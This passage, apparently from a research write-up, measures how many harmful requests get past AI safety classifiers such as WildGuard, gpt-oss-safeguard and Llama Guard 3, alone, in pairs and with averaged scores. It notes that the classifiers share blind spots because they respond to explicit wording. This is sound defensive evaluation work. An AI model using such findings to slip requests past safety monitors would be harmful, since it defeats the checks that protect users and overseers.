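where a and b are the numbers that each lets through alone. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard at the shared limit, this gives 149, compared with the 163 that Karne observed. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two classifiers missed more requests together than the formula predicts, as one would expect if they all respond to explicit wording.

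Averaging two classifiers' scores often works better than flagging a prompt whenever either one does. Karne ranked each request's score among the scores of ordinary prompts, averaged the two classifiers' ranks and set a new threshold at 1%. Averaging let fewer requests through than flagging on either score for 13 of the 21 pairs, but it did worse for every pair that included Llama Guard 3. With averaging, only one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, beat the best single classifier. It let 133 requests through, 20 fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.
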